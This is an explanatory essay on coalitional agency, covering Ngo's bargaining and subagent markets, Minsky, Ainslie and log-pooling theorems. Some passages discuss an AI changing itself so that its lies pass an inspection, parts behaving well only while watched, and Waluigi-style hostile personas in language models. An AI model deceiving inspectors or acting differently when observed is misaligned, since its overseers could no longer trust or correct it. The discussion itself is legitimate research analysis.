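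A standard argument holds that somebody could exploit such a couple. Once the job has fallen through, a stranger could offer, for a small fee, to move them from Atlanta to Boston, which they seem to prefer. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they are following the plan they made when Bob's prospects were good and still count what he stood to gain as a reason to let Alice have her way.

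One critic replied that Alice and Bob could do better with insurance. They could plan to move to Boston, with Bob compensating Alice if he doesn't get the job. Garrabrant agrees they should do this if they can transfer utility freely, but he assumes they can't for a decision this large. Another critic pointed out that an ordinary utility function can describe the couple if it counts "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes. This is true, but almost any behaviour fits some utility function if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, so having one does little to help predict where the couple will live.

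The independence axiom remains controversial. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms of expected utility as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the one that contributes most to the theory. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom with an argument about sequences of choices, but notes that the axiom conflicts with some preferences that seem rational. Garrabrant's example shows that a couple can reasonably violate the axiom if they care about fairness and keep to their plans. It doesn't show how they would learn each other's utilities, which is the problem Ngo's 2025 proposal focuses on.

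### Bargaining over how to decide

Suppose Alice and Bob are about to marry and want all their decisions to fit together. Ngo thinks the efficient arrangement would be to make one of them a dictator who takes full account of the other's wishes. But Alice wouldn't trust Bob with that much power, because once he had it he would have no incentive to keep considering her wishes. Each will want to keep some control, even if this means she sometimes books a holiday for the week he has arranged to have the roof repaired. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

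Members can't solve this by agreeing on outcomes in advance, because they would have to decide what to do in every situation that might arise. Two people opening a bookshop can't foresee every illness, flood and offer from a rival. They can agree that one will choose the stock and the other will handle the money, and this agreement will still apply when something unexpected happens. Bargaining theory is normally used to find an answer to one particular problem, but Ngo would use it to choose a procedure. The bookshop's owners might, for example, pick the procedure with the highest product of their expected utilities.

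He also wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible. His best-known example is the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Other simple candidates include drawing lots to see who decides, voting between two options, and letting one member pick another to decide. He compares four things that a coalition could agree on:

| What the members agree on | Advantages | Disadvantages |
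|---|---|---|
| A full policy, with an action for every situation | Pareto-optimal | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| A utility maximiser | Obeys the axioms of expected utility | Inflexible, and the members can't build it from what they know |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can build it | Open to manipulation, and hard to reason about |
| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

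The procedures are hard to reason about because they have no beliefs or goals of their own. An observer can predict a utility maximiser by asking what would best serve its goals, but to predict the bookshop, the observer has to know what each owner wants and which decisions each owner controls.

Cut-and-choose is less secure than Ngo suggests. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, she is sure to get what she considers half. But if she knows that Bob will take any piece with a cherry on it, she can cut him a thin slice with the cherry and keep the rest. The rule protects both of them from getting less than what they consider half, but it doesn't stop Alice from using what she knows about Bob to get more.

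A more general objection comes from the revelation principle, a result in economics. Suppose two sisters submit sealed bids for their mother's painting, and the winner pays her own bid. One values it at £800 but bids only £400. A new procedure could ask each sister what the painting is worth to her and then enter half that amount as her bid. If halving was already the best strategy, neither sister now has any reason to lie, and the result is the same as before. A critic of Ngo concluded that calling coalitions incentive-compatible is almost uninformative, since any procedure is equivalent to one in which honesty is the best strategy. The critic would measure how far a group is one agent by how little its members lose to friction. The critic is right about the label, but Ngo can still reply that private information limits which results any procedure can reach, and that the result that maximizes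 a weighted sum of the members' true utilities is often out of reach.

Someone else suggested that two AI systems could avoid the problem by jointly building their successor. Each would watch the construction, check the successor's code, and then shut down and hand over its resources. Ngo thinks this could work for systems whose goals are written out in their code, but not for neural networks that nobody can interpret. He adds that a system might change itself to make its lies true. If it had claimed that it would be furious to get less cake, it could make that so, and then pass the inspection with a stronger bargaining position.

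In this exchange, Ngo conceded that agents with simple, readable goals can merge more easily than others. One company can buy another because both aim to make money for shareholders, and kingdoms once merged through royal marriages because the royal family's interests stood in for the country's. The person who raised the point fears that people and AI systems will feel pressure to simplify their goals before they understand them, so that they can join winning coalitions. Ngo hopes to find a way for agents with complicated goals to get the same benefits. He is optimistic partly because most existing agents would not want to simplify their goals, so they have a reason to cooperate against competition that pushes them to do so.

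### Adding conflict to active inference

Ngo also arrives at coalitional agency by starting from a single mind. In active inference, a theory of the brain that Kulveit favours, each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the lowest layer predicts sensory input. Ngo calls a belief a goal if it is so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than revising it. For example, a thirsty woman confidently predicts that she is about to drink, and picking up the glass is the easiest way to make the prediction correct.

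The theory represents goals as probabilities. Leaving aside the value of gathering information, the woman maximises expected utility if we treat the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility. One reader objected that the definition also turns biases and addictions into goals. For example, a gambler's unshakeable belief that his luck is about to change would count as something he wants.

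Ngo complains that active inference doesn't explain how goals within a mind compete. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. If we require strict consistency, the clusters will be small, such as someone's beliefs and goals about one object, but if we are more lenient, a whole ideology can count as one subagent.

When subagents disagree, the standard approach is to average their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. If one subagent puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent with a confidence of 1, and another puts it at 80 per cent with a confidence of 3, the average is (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) / 4, or 65 per cent. If the first subagent falsely reports a confidence of 3, the average falls to 50 per cent. Ngo would replace such averages with prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for control of action, and votes for values.

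### One Saturday, three mechanisms

Suppose Hana has a free Saturday and three subagents. One wants exercise, one wants time with friends and one wants rest, and they hold 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the votes respectively. She is considering a hill walk, lunch with friends or a day on the sofa. If she goes for the walk and it rains, she will go home to the sofa.

Hana's subagents first vote on what the day should achieve. Ngo suggests random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for a "parliament" of moral outlooks. One ballot is drawn at random, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A voter affects the result only if her ballot is drawn, so she has no reason to vote for anything but her favourite unless she makes a deal. Hana doesn't have to draw a ballot here, because Ngo would use the vote shares themselves as the target: 40 per cent exercise,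 40 per cent friends and 20 per cent rest.

She also needs to know whether it will rain. In the prediction market, a share pays £1 if it rains. Subagents that think rain is more likely than the price implies will buy shares, and the others will sell. Subagents can also profit by correcting inconsistent prices. If "rain" cost 30p and "no rain" cost 80p, a subagent could sell one of each for £1.10 and pay out only £1. If the price of "rain" settles at 30p, the walk has a 70 per cent chance of providing exercise and a 30 per cent chance of providing rest.

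Ngo would judge a plan by how far its likely results diverge from the vote, but he doesn't say how to measure the divergence. One simple way is to take the smaller of each result's vote share and its chance under the plan, then add these up, so that a higher score means a closer match. The walk scores 40 + 0 + 20 = 60, lunch scores 40 and the sofa scores 20.

Finally, the subagents bid for control of the day. Ngo prefers an auction to a market because a plan needs one agent in charge of all its parts. A subagent can profit from predicting a single step of a plan, but Hana won't get her walk if one subagent puts on her boots while another settles her on the sofa. In the auction Ngo borrows from Abram Demski and others, the winner pays its bid and receives the reward that its plan earns. If the reward is the plan's score, the subagent backing the walk can bid up to 60 without expecting a loss,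 and it wins by bidding 41. If it bid 75 to make the walk look better, it would expect to lose 15. A reader of Ngo's proposal replied that a subagent might still overbid now to mislead its rivals and profit later.

The mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Suppose the subagent that wants lunch buys so many "rain" shares that the price rises to 90p. The walk now seems to offer only a 10 per cent chance of exercise, so its score falls to 10 + 0 + 20 = 30, and lunch wins the auction. The subagent will probably lose money on its shares, but it may think lunch is worth the loss. Other subagents could profit by selling shares until the price fell again, if they had enough money and noticed in time. Mechanisms that each create good incentives on their own therefore don't guarantee good incentives for the whole mind.

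### Compromises and threats

Random-ballot voting encourages compromise. Suppose the subagents that want exercise and friends each have 40 per cent of the votes. Each rates its favourite day at 10, the other two days at 0, and a cycle ride with friends at 7. If they vote separately, each expects 0.4 × 10 = 4. If they both vote for the ride, each expects 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. The pair can then bargain with other groups in the same way, and Ngo expects this process to build coalitions of coalitions.

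But the same bargaining rewards extreme opening demands. The exercise subagent could threaten to vote for a swim in a freezing reservoir, which the friends subagent rates at −10. Without a deal, the friends subagent would then expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 0. It would therefore accept any joint plan it rates above 0, even though before the threat it would have rejected any plan it rated below 5.

Ngo concedes that random-ballot voting doesn't resist threats once voters can bargain. He suggests exploring ROSE values, a bargaining solution that was designed to resist threats and also gives up independence, but he doesn't turn it into a voting rule. A coalition that used his scheme as it stands would favour members who could make believable threats.

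### Whether the two routes meet

Business partners who bargain over procedures may settle on a procedure that has no beliefs or goals. According to Ngo, Hana's modified mind has both, because the market's prices serve as its beliefs and the result of the vote serves as its goals. His coalitional agency hypothesis is that utility maximisers who bargained ideally over how to make decisions would in many cases arrive at something like Hana's markets, auctions and votes. An observer could then apply the intentional stance to the coalition as a whole, without considering each member separately.

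Nobody has proved Ngo's hypothesis, and he describes the work as vague and tentative. His main evidence is Critch's result that members who disagree about the facts should bet their influence on who is right, which resembles a prediction market. But Critch assumes that members know one another's beliefs and can agree on a full policy. Ngo turned to procedures because real members usually can't do either, so the result gives his hypothesis only limited support.

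Two later papers develop related mathematics, but neither establishes Ngo's hypothesis. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when pooling beliefs benefits every member. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) combines active inference with cooperative game theory. It gives each possible coalition a probability proportional to exp(*βv*), where *v* is the coalition's value and *β* sets how strongly value affects the probability. If *β* is 1, a coalition worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

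Ngo still holds the broader idea. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he believes that the principles of agency are scale-free, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve research on AI alignment. MATS, a programme where he mentors newer researchers, lists his interests as how subagents form robust larger agents and how those larger agents change their subagents' values.

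### Whether a coalition would become a dictatorship

A critic who debated Ngo after a conference on agent foundations thinks coalitions like Hana's are unstable. Her subagents could draw lots for a leader and obey it from then on, which would turn her into an ordinary utility maximiser. The critic compares a well-made agent to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs. They work together so closely that an observer can treat the colony as one animal. The critic expects evolution, or any other process that improves an agent, to turn subagents into closely coordinated parts in the same way.

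Ngo replies that choosing a leader at random is very far from Pareto-optimal, which is true for most realistic preferences. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares of a cake, tossing a coin for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while an even split gives each about 0.71. But it isn't true in Ngo's own example, where their utilities rise linearly with their shares. There, the toss and the even split both give each of them 0.5, and the toss is Pareto-optimal.

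He also argues that countries often fall into dictatorship, but that countries that avoid it tend to overtake the dictatorships. Another participant in the debate thought this might stop being true once AI systems can do most human work, because a dictator would no longer depend on a productive population. Both are speculating from a short stretch of history, and none of Hana's subagents is obviously comparable to a dictator who needs no workers.

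The critic also denied that every agent has to be a coalition. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the results, and it has no subagents. Ngo accepts that the division into parts must end somewhere. He thinks the lowest-level subagents have tasks so narrow that we can treat them as utility maximisers. For example, one might get 1 for picking up a cup within the next second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over.

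He thinks separate subagents are most useful to an agent that can't calculate everything. A top chess program can safely make a move that violates every rule of thumb, because it has worked out the consequences. A person with a clever plan for making money usually hasn't worked out the consequences, so it helps if another part of her can object that schemes like this tend to fail, even if that part can't find the flaw in the plan. The critic later came to doubt that the standard theory of belief and decision is a complete account of intelligence, but remained unconvinced that coalitional agency is the right replacement.

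### Choosing to listen

Another critic thought that coalitional agency unnecessarily restricts how one can build an agent. An ordinary agent could decide to listen to others and act as their coalition would wish. It could even commit to following their advice before knowing what the advice would be.

Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company, since individuals could make separate contracts with one another. In principle they could, but it is easier to describe one personnel policy than thousands of agreements between pairs of employees. The concept also makes it easier to notice things that are hard to see in separate contracts, such as a struggle over the personnel policy. The critic answered that companies may be useful units without being the only agents, and that individuals might already have everything Ngo wants from coalitions.

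Each of them is partly right. If the listening agent can't go back on its commitment, it will behave just as the coalition would, and we can use whichever description is more convenient. If it can go back on it, the people it listens to are in the same position as Alice with a considerate dictator for a husband.

### Organisational rot

Coalitional agency may also make an agent slow and clumsy. Ngo takes this worry from the economist Robin Hanson's writing on organisational rot. An organisation is modular if its departments can do most of their work, and change how they do it, without affecting one another. Over time, organisations lose this modularity and work less well. Ngo admits that a coalition risks the same problem by letting many subagents influence each decision. A publishing house with five departments has ten pairs that might have to consult each other, while one with twenty departments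 has 190.

Ngo suggests two remedies. The coalition could draw clear boundaries around what each subagent decides, so that the publisher's designers choose the covers without asking the accountants. Or it could reorganise its subagents from time to time, but they have little reason to trust a plan imposed from above, since they may lose their influence. Ngo wonders whether they could instead make many small changes, each of which settles a conflict between neighbours, but he hasn't worked out how.

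One reader of his 2024 post argued that rot comes from subagents competing to find ways around the boundaries, not from the loss of the boundaries itself. If the accountants have no say over covers, they might block an expensive one by delaying the printer's invoice. Letting them object openly might lead to a cheaper cover that everyone can accept. This is plausible for covers, where the two departments have something to trade, but a publisher with twenty departments bargaining openly over every cover would publish very few books.

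## The view that one mind is itself a coalition of parts

Coalitional agency assumes that a person such as Hana already has parts with interests of their own. Two older theories describe what those parts might be. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought a mind consists of many small processes that run at the same time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks a person's parts come one after another, so the self who sets an early alarm has to deal with the self who hears it ring.

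### Minsky's society of mind

In the late 1960s, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that could copy towers of toy blocks. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), they found that no single method was enough even for this. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape by sight alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. Minsky and Papert came to think that only a society of different processes could manage such a task, whereas most AI researchers at the time pictured a problem solver as a single explorer wandering over a landscape of goals.

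Minsky (1986), in the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, proposes to build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, but most of them aren't agents in Dennett's sense, because we can predict something as simple as a subroutine without attributing beliefs and goals to it. His glossary defines an "agency" as any assembly of parts considered in terms of what it can accomplish as a unit, regardless of what each part does by itself. An agency that builds towers is therefore a better candidate for a subagent than any routine inside it.

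Minsky illustrates conflict with a child who likes both building things and knocking them down. An agent called Wrecker smashes things, but there is nothing to smash, so it activates Builder. The two conflict once the tower is high enough for Wrecker, because Builder would still make it taller. The simplest policy is to let Wrecker decide, since it activated Builder, but Minsky thinks that in a real child the decision would depend on many other agents. Under his principle of non-compromise, the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take control. If Builder and Wrecker both serve the child's wish to play, a long conflict between them may end with the child going off to eat.

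These parts don't negotiate as Hana's do. Singh warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because people can take on almost any task, while Minsky's agents are highly specialised. Most of them are too simple to understand one another's messages. Minsky was already asking how this simplicity limits communication within a mind in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977). Builder and Wrecker could hardly bargain over the height of the next tower. But Minsky proposed a kind of agent, the K-line, that switches on a set of other agents that solved a similar problem before. A mind can therefore reassemble a successful coalition without any of its members agreeing to it.

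Minsky's theory gives some support to the claim that minds have parts, but very little to the claim that the parts bargain. It is also hard to test. Minsky presented it in fragments, and Singh reported in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of it.

### Ainslie's successive selves

Conventional theories, as Ainslie (2005), in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, describes them, put a governing faculty such as the ego in charge of a person's choices. This faculty discounts future rewards at a constant rate, so it values them consistently as time passes. Ainslie (2001), in *Breakdown of Will*, argues that a person is more like a population of bargaining agents than a chain of command. His reason is that people discount the future along a different curve, a hyperbola. In its simplest form,

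value = amount / (1 + delay).

Suppose Lena has a test every Monday and an invitation to a party every Friday. The party is worth 5 to her. Doing well in the test is worth 10, but it comes three days later, and she can't have both. If we measure delay in days, this is how she values them as the week goes on:

| | Party | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| Wednesday | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
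| Friday | 5/1 = 5 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

On Sunday she plans to stay in and study. By Wednesday she is undecided, and on Friday she goes to the party. She has learned nothing new about the party or the test, and only the delays have changed. Her preference wouldn't change under constant discounting. If each day of delay multiplied value by a fixed fraction *d*, the test would be worth 2*d*³ times as much as the party every day from Sunday to Friday.

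Lena on Sunday and Lena on Friday therefore want different things, and each has some power over the other. On Sunday she might give a friend £50, which the friend keeps if Lena goes to the party. Someone who always ranked the two evenings the same way would have no reason to set up such a penalty for herself.

She can also do it without the friend, if she treats each Friday as a precedent. On Thursday the party is worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the test 10/5 = 2, so if she considers this week alone, she will go. But suppose she believes that if she goes this week, she will go every week. She is then comparing four parties with four tests over the next month:

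- Parties: 5/2 + 5/9 + 5/16 + 5/23 ≈ 3.59
- Tests: 10/5 + 10/12 + 10/19 + 10/26 ≈ 3.74

Now she prefers to study, because the later weeks are all far enough away for the test to look better, and together they outweigh this week's party. Three weeks would not quite be enough. If she waits until Friday evening to think about it, the party is worth its full 5, and she needs more than a year of future Fridays to prefer studying, so she has good reason to decide early in the week.

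Only Lena's later selves enforce this rule, and each has reason to keep it only if she expects the others to keep it too. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) calls such arrangements self-enforcing contracts between a person's selves at different times, and says they arise because people repeatedly predict their own behaviour. A review of *Breakdown of Will* describes the will as a bargaining situation, with no separate organ behind it. Exceptions can undermine the rule. If this Friday is a friend's birthday, Lena can tell herself that going won't count as a precedent, and if she believes that, she leaves the future tests out of the comparison. If she can find such an exception every week, the rule no longer constrains her.

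Experimenters have confirmed three consequences of the curve. Subjects switch to the smaller reward as it gets close, they commit themselves in advance, and they choose less impulsively when they decide on a whole series at once instead of one case at a time. We would expect the last finding if Lena's arithmetic is roughly right, but it doesn't show that people resist temptation in daily life by adding up precedents.

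### Whether the parts predict anything

A reader of Kulveit's conversation with Claude objected that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. The reader wrote that the idea has been around since Minsky but is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a person this way is possible but isn't very useful. The reader also expects it to be a poor model of the first AI systems with general intelligence, which they think will have separate components with different abilities, none of them much like an agent.

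Kulveit's own test suggests an answer, because whether it helps to model something as an agent doesn't depend on its anatomy. An observer can usefully predict a sales department's behaviour even if its staff sit on four different floors. The reader accepts this test by complaining about useful work, so the reader and Kulveit disagree about whether positing subagents helps predict what people do.

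Lena's £50 is some evidence that it does. A model that gives her one fixed set of desires can't explain the payment, but a sceptic could explain it with the curve alone, by saying that she is one person who knows her preferences will change. The idea of several selves becomes more useful when they act strategically towards one another, as when Lena tells her friends on Sunday that she is ill so that nobody will invite her out on Friday, then rings them on Friday to say she has recovered.

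Ainslie can answer the neuroscientists more easily because he holds that this bargaining needs no separate faculty of will and no brain centres with incompatible goals. The same brain can produce Sunday's preference and Friday's. A brain scan that found no small agents would count against Minsky far more than against him. But Ainslie has to concede that his model doesn't let us predict a unique preference from the incentives a person faces, which is a real weakness in a theory that must be justified by its predictions. Whether Lena studies depends on whether she expects to keep her rule, and the same payoffs fit either expectation. We can predict that one lapse will make the next more likely, but not when the first will come.

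In *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, an agent is coherent to the extent that its subagents can act as a working coalition even when they disagree. A coherent person can still have inner conflicts, but she can settle them and keep to the settlement when her mood changes. By this standard, Lena is coherent in the weeks when she keeps her rule.

### Managed parts and trusted parts

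Lena can deal with her Friday self by attaching a penalty to going to the party, or by relying on that self also wanting to preserve the rule. One of Ngo's correspondents similarly distinguished subagents that the rest of the mind manages from subagents that it trusts, and proposed replacing the usual distinction between goals an agent has for their own sake and goals it has only as means with this one.

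Suppose a man wants caffeine and decides on coffee, and some part of his mind takes on the task of getting it. Then he finds the coffee machine broken and decides to have tea. He doesn't want the coffee-seeking part to keep pursuing coffee by sending him to a café across town or sabotaging the tea. Yet we should expect an agent left to itself to do that, since agents steer towards their goals. The correspondent guesses that minds meet this problem so often that they have developed general ways of managing their parts. They confine a part to a narrow task, make it report what it is doing, hide certain options from it, punish it for disobedience and switch it off when they no longer need it. On this view, a goal that looks like a mere means, such as getting coffee for the caffeine, is the goal of a closely managed part.

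A trusted part, by contrast, may pursue its aims in any way. The mind relies on it because the part already values things that help cooperation, such as honesty, openness and a willingness to accept correction. It would let the man have his tea without anyone forcing it to. Most parts fall between the extremes, though the correspondent thinks they cluster towards the ends.

On this account, when a mind manages a part to prevent a few dangerous actions, it usually has to block many harmless ones too. The part then fails so often that others can't depend on it. Similarly, a company that requires three signatures for every purchase will prevent some fraud but also run short of basic supplies. The correspondent fears a similar effect among AI systems, where loosely managed ones may outmanoeuvre those under tight control.

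The evidence for all this is one person's observation of minds, with no experiments. The case for trust also assumes that the mind can tell which parts deserve it. A part that behaved well only while others were watching would pass for a trusted one, and management exists to guard against that. Still, the distinction between managed and trusted parts is more useful than the word "subagent" because it helps an observer predict what will happen when plans change. A managed part gives way because it has to, so removing the controls would show whether a part that gave way was a trusted one.

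### Parts as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo propose a way to measure how much parts gain by belonging to a whole in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They have language models in mind, which give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They treat any agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, the same probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it wants.

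If agent *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*), its welfare when *o* happens is log *P*ᵢ(*o*). They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to give the training text as high a log-probability as possible. When several agents combine into a whole with the distribution *P*, agent *i* gains if

Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) > Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*).

The left side is the part's expected welfare if the whole's distribution determines what happens, and the right side is the part's expected welfare if its own distribution does.

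Two standard methods combine the members' probabilities. Linear pooling takes their weighted average, which amounts to picking one member at random, with a chance equal to its weight, and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one. This gives the same answer as adding up the members' weighted utilities, as Harsanyi does, and turning the sum back into probabilities. It also lets any member veto an outcome by assigning it zero probability, which makes the combined probability zero.

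Suppose Omar has two subagents with views about his evening. Both mostly expect to stay at home, but one leans towards the opera and the other towards a boxing match. With equal weights, the pools are:

| | Home | Opera | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera subagent | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Boxing subagent | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

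For the logarithmic pool, we take the square root of the product in each column. Home gets √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.80, and the other two get √(0.19 × 0.01) ≈ 0.044 each. The three values add up to about 0.887, and dividing each by that total gives 0.902, 0.049 and 0.049.

Compared with deciding alone, the opera subagent's welfare changes by

(0.902 − 0.80) ln 0.80 + (0.049 − 0.19) ln 0.19 + (0.049 − 0.01) ln 0.01 ≈ −0.023 + 0.234 − 0.180 = 0.031.

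The opera subagent gains about 0.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and by symmetry so does the boxing subagent. Under linear pooling, the chance of opera falls by 0.09, the chance of boxing rises by 0.09, and each subagent loses about 0.265 nats.

The logarithmic pool helps because it moves probability towards the outcome the members agree on. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove the general result using the same pattern of one shared default and a private sideline for each member. Whenever there are at least three outcomes, they can construct groups of any size in which every member strictly gains, for any weights that don't give one member all the weight.

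### Where no coalition can please everyone

With only two outcomes, two subagents who disagree can't both come out ahead. If agent *i* gives the first outcome a probability of *x*ᵢ and the pool gives it *x*, the agent's gain is

(*x* − *x*ᵢ) log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)).

An agent that favours an outcome gains only if the pool favours that outcome more strongly than the agent does. The pool always lies between the two members. If one gives the opera 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, the pool gives it about 0.79. The first member then gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the members favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

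Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes. An agent's gain is *H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ), which is its own uncertainty minus the pool's uncertainty, minus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. Here *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An average of different distributions is always more uncertain than its members are on average, so the weighted average of the members' gains is negative and at least one member loses.

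Even logarithmic pooling can't reconcile everyone. For a group of any size, there are members who can't all gain, whatever positive weights they choose.

These theorems depend heavily on treating an agent's expectations as its desires. Suppose one person wants sun but gives rain a probability of 0.9, and another wants rain but gives sun 0.9. Their logarithmic pool gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so both gain even with only two outcomes, because the probability of what each wants rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The paper uses a similar construction to show that unanimous gains are easy to find when welfare can be defined in any way.

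The baseline is also peculiar. On this measure the opera subagent likes staying at home best, and it would gain about 0.32 nats by staying at home every night. That is ten times what it gains from the coalition, and staying at home requires no partner. The subagent counts as gaining from the pool only because we compare the pool with an agent that chooses at random according to its own probabilities, going to the opera on roughly one night in five although it likes that less. This baseline makes sense for a language model, which usually samples its next token from its probabilities, but it makes less sense for Omar.

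### Parts of parts

In a scale-free theory, parts must be able to have parts of their own, and logarithmic pooling allows this. If we replace one subagent with several smaller ones that split its weight and whose pooled distribution matches its own, the distribution of the whole stays the same. The whole is also the same type of thing as its members, which is Kulveit's first requirement.

Their welfare is another matter. Split the opera subagent into two equally weighted parts, one that can't bear boxing and one that hardly minds it:

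| | Home | Opera | Boxing | Gain from the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera subagent | 0.800 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Part that can't bear boxing | 0.807 | 0.192 | 0.001 | −0.12 |
| Part that hardly minds boxing | 0.734 | 0.174 | 0.092 | 0.27 |

The two parts pool to exactly the opera subagent, and the probabilities for Omar's evenings are unchanged. But the part that can't bear boxing now faces a 5 per cent chance of it and is worse off in the coalition. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that this can happen in any group where everyone gains. They give the example of a person who fits in well with a hard-working group although her desire for sleep does not. Kulveit would like to define a whole as kind to its parts when all of them gain. Under that definition, a whole can be kind to its parts even if some of the smaller parts within them are worse off.

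If a subagent gains from being part of a whole, identical copies of it gain too, and so do parts that differ from it only slightly. But if every part is almost the same as the whole, they can't all strictly gain from forming it. A coalition in which every part gains is fairly robust, because any whole with a sufficiently similar distribution can also divide into parts that all gain.

Almost any agent can be divided in almost any way, which is the most awkward result for anyone looking for real subagents. If a distribution gives every outcome some probability, we can split it into any number of different parts with any weights. We can also choose some of the parts in advance and then construct at least two others so that the pool matches the original distribution. Omar's probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 are the pool of his opera and boxing subagents. They are also the equally weighted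 pool of an indifferent part, which gives each outcome a third, and a fanatic, which gives home more than 0.99. Both descriptions make the same predictions about his evenings. The requirement that every part gain rules out the second, because the fanatic loses, but preferring divisions in which every part gains isn't evidence about what is going on in Omar's head.

### The Luigi and Waluigi personas

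In AI safety, the paper applies its ideas to the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Some people have reported that language models become easier to prompt into hostile behaviour after developers train them to be, say, helpful. The paper calls this an empirical phenomenon, but cites forum posts and a newsletter for it.

In the model, Luigi is a component of the pool with a desirable pattern of probabilities. Each component has a profile, which records how much more or less it favours each outcome than it does on average. Two profiles are opposed if their product, averaged over the whole's distribution, is negative, which means that one tends to favour what the other disfavours. Suppose somebody increases Luigi's weight while keeping the whole's behaviour almost unchanged, as developers often try to do to preserve a model's other abilities.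 Something must cancel the effect of the added weight, and the theorem gives a lower limit on how much the opposed components must grow.

Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.10, his profile has length 1, and the whole may move by at most 0.04. The cancelling pull must then be at least 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. If Waluigi opposes Luigi with a strength of 0.5, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. This ignores a small error term, because the theorem is an approximation for small changes.

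But all the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both grow, other components must shrink. In this example the missing 0.22 has to come from components that are neutral towards Luigi. If some of it comes from a friendly component, Waluigi doesn't have to grow as much. A component that supports Luigi with a strength of 0.6 could supply the whole 0.06 offset by giving up 0.10 of its weight, and then Waluigi need not grow at all. The paper also states a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed component and no other component loses weight. In that case the weights can add up to one only if Waluigi shrinks, so it can't produce the rise it is meant to illustrate. The general inequality still holds, but it establishes only that something must offset Luigi's growth, and that need not be a villain.

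A further theorem compares two ways of making a bad outcome less likely when the model may change only a little. One is to strengthen Luigi. The other, which Lee, Kondor and Ngo call shattering, is to bring out Waluigi deliberately and then suppress him. Shattering can achieve a strictly larger reduction. This advantage is plausible if bringing out Waluigi lets developers target something they couldn't reach before. The comparison assumes that the suppression works, and developers might want better assurance of that because the first step makes the model more hostile.

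These results are all theorems about a model of networks, and the paper does not test them on trained networks. The mathematics applies widely, since most modern language models compute their final probabilities in a way that turns any sum of internal scores into a logarithmic pool. But that shows only that a network can be written as a pool of parts, which is true of almost every distribution. The paper says explicitly that its components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona, and that names such as Luigi are only suggestive. It also considers one moment at a time, whereas a persona matters because it persists over a whole conversation. A fixed formula combines the parts, so they never bargain, lie or break a promise.

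To show that a real network contains a Waluigi, researchers would have to identify its components before training, strengthen one of them, and find that the predicted opposing component grew by at least the predicted amount.

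## How to tell whether a group acts as one agent

An airline that drops a half-empty route may be trying to save money, or someone may have forgotten to renew its landing slots. Watching the airline won't always show which explanation is right, but changing its circumstances might. If a regional government offers a subsidy for the route and the airline brings it back, it looks much more likely that the airline was trying to save money. The most developed test of group agency relies on changes of this kind.

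### Replacing several agents with one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) start from a detailed causal model of what each member of a group can do, what each wants and how their actions affect the world. They then look for a simpler model in which one rational decision-maker replaces several members. This gives two ways to predict the effect of a change, such as a new price. We can make the change in the detailed model, work out how the members respond, and summarise the result in the simpler model's terms, or we can make the matching change in the simpler model and work out what its single decision-maker would do. The group counts as one agent if the two methods always agree.

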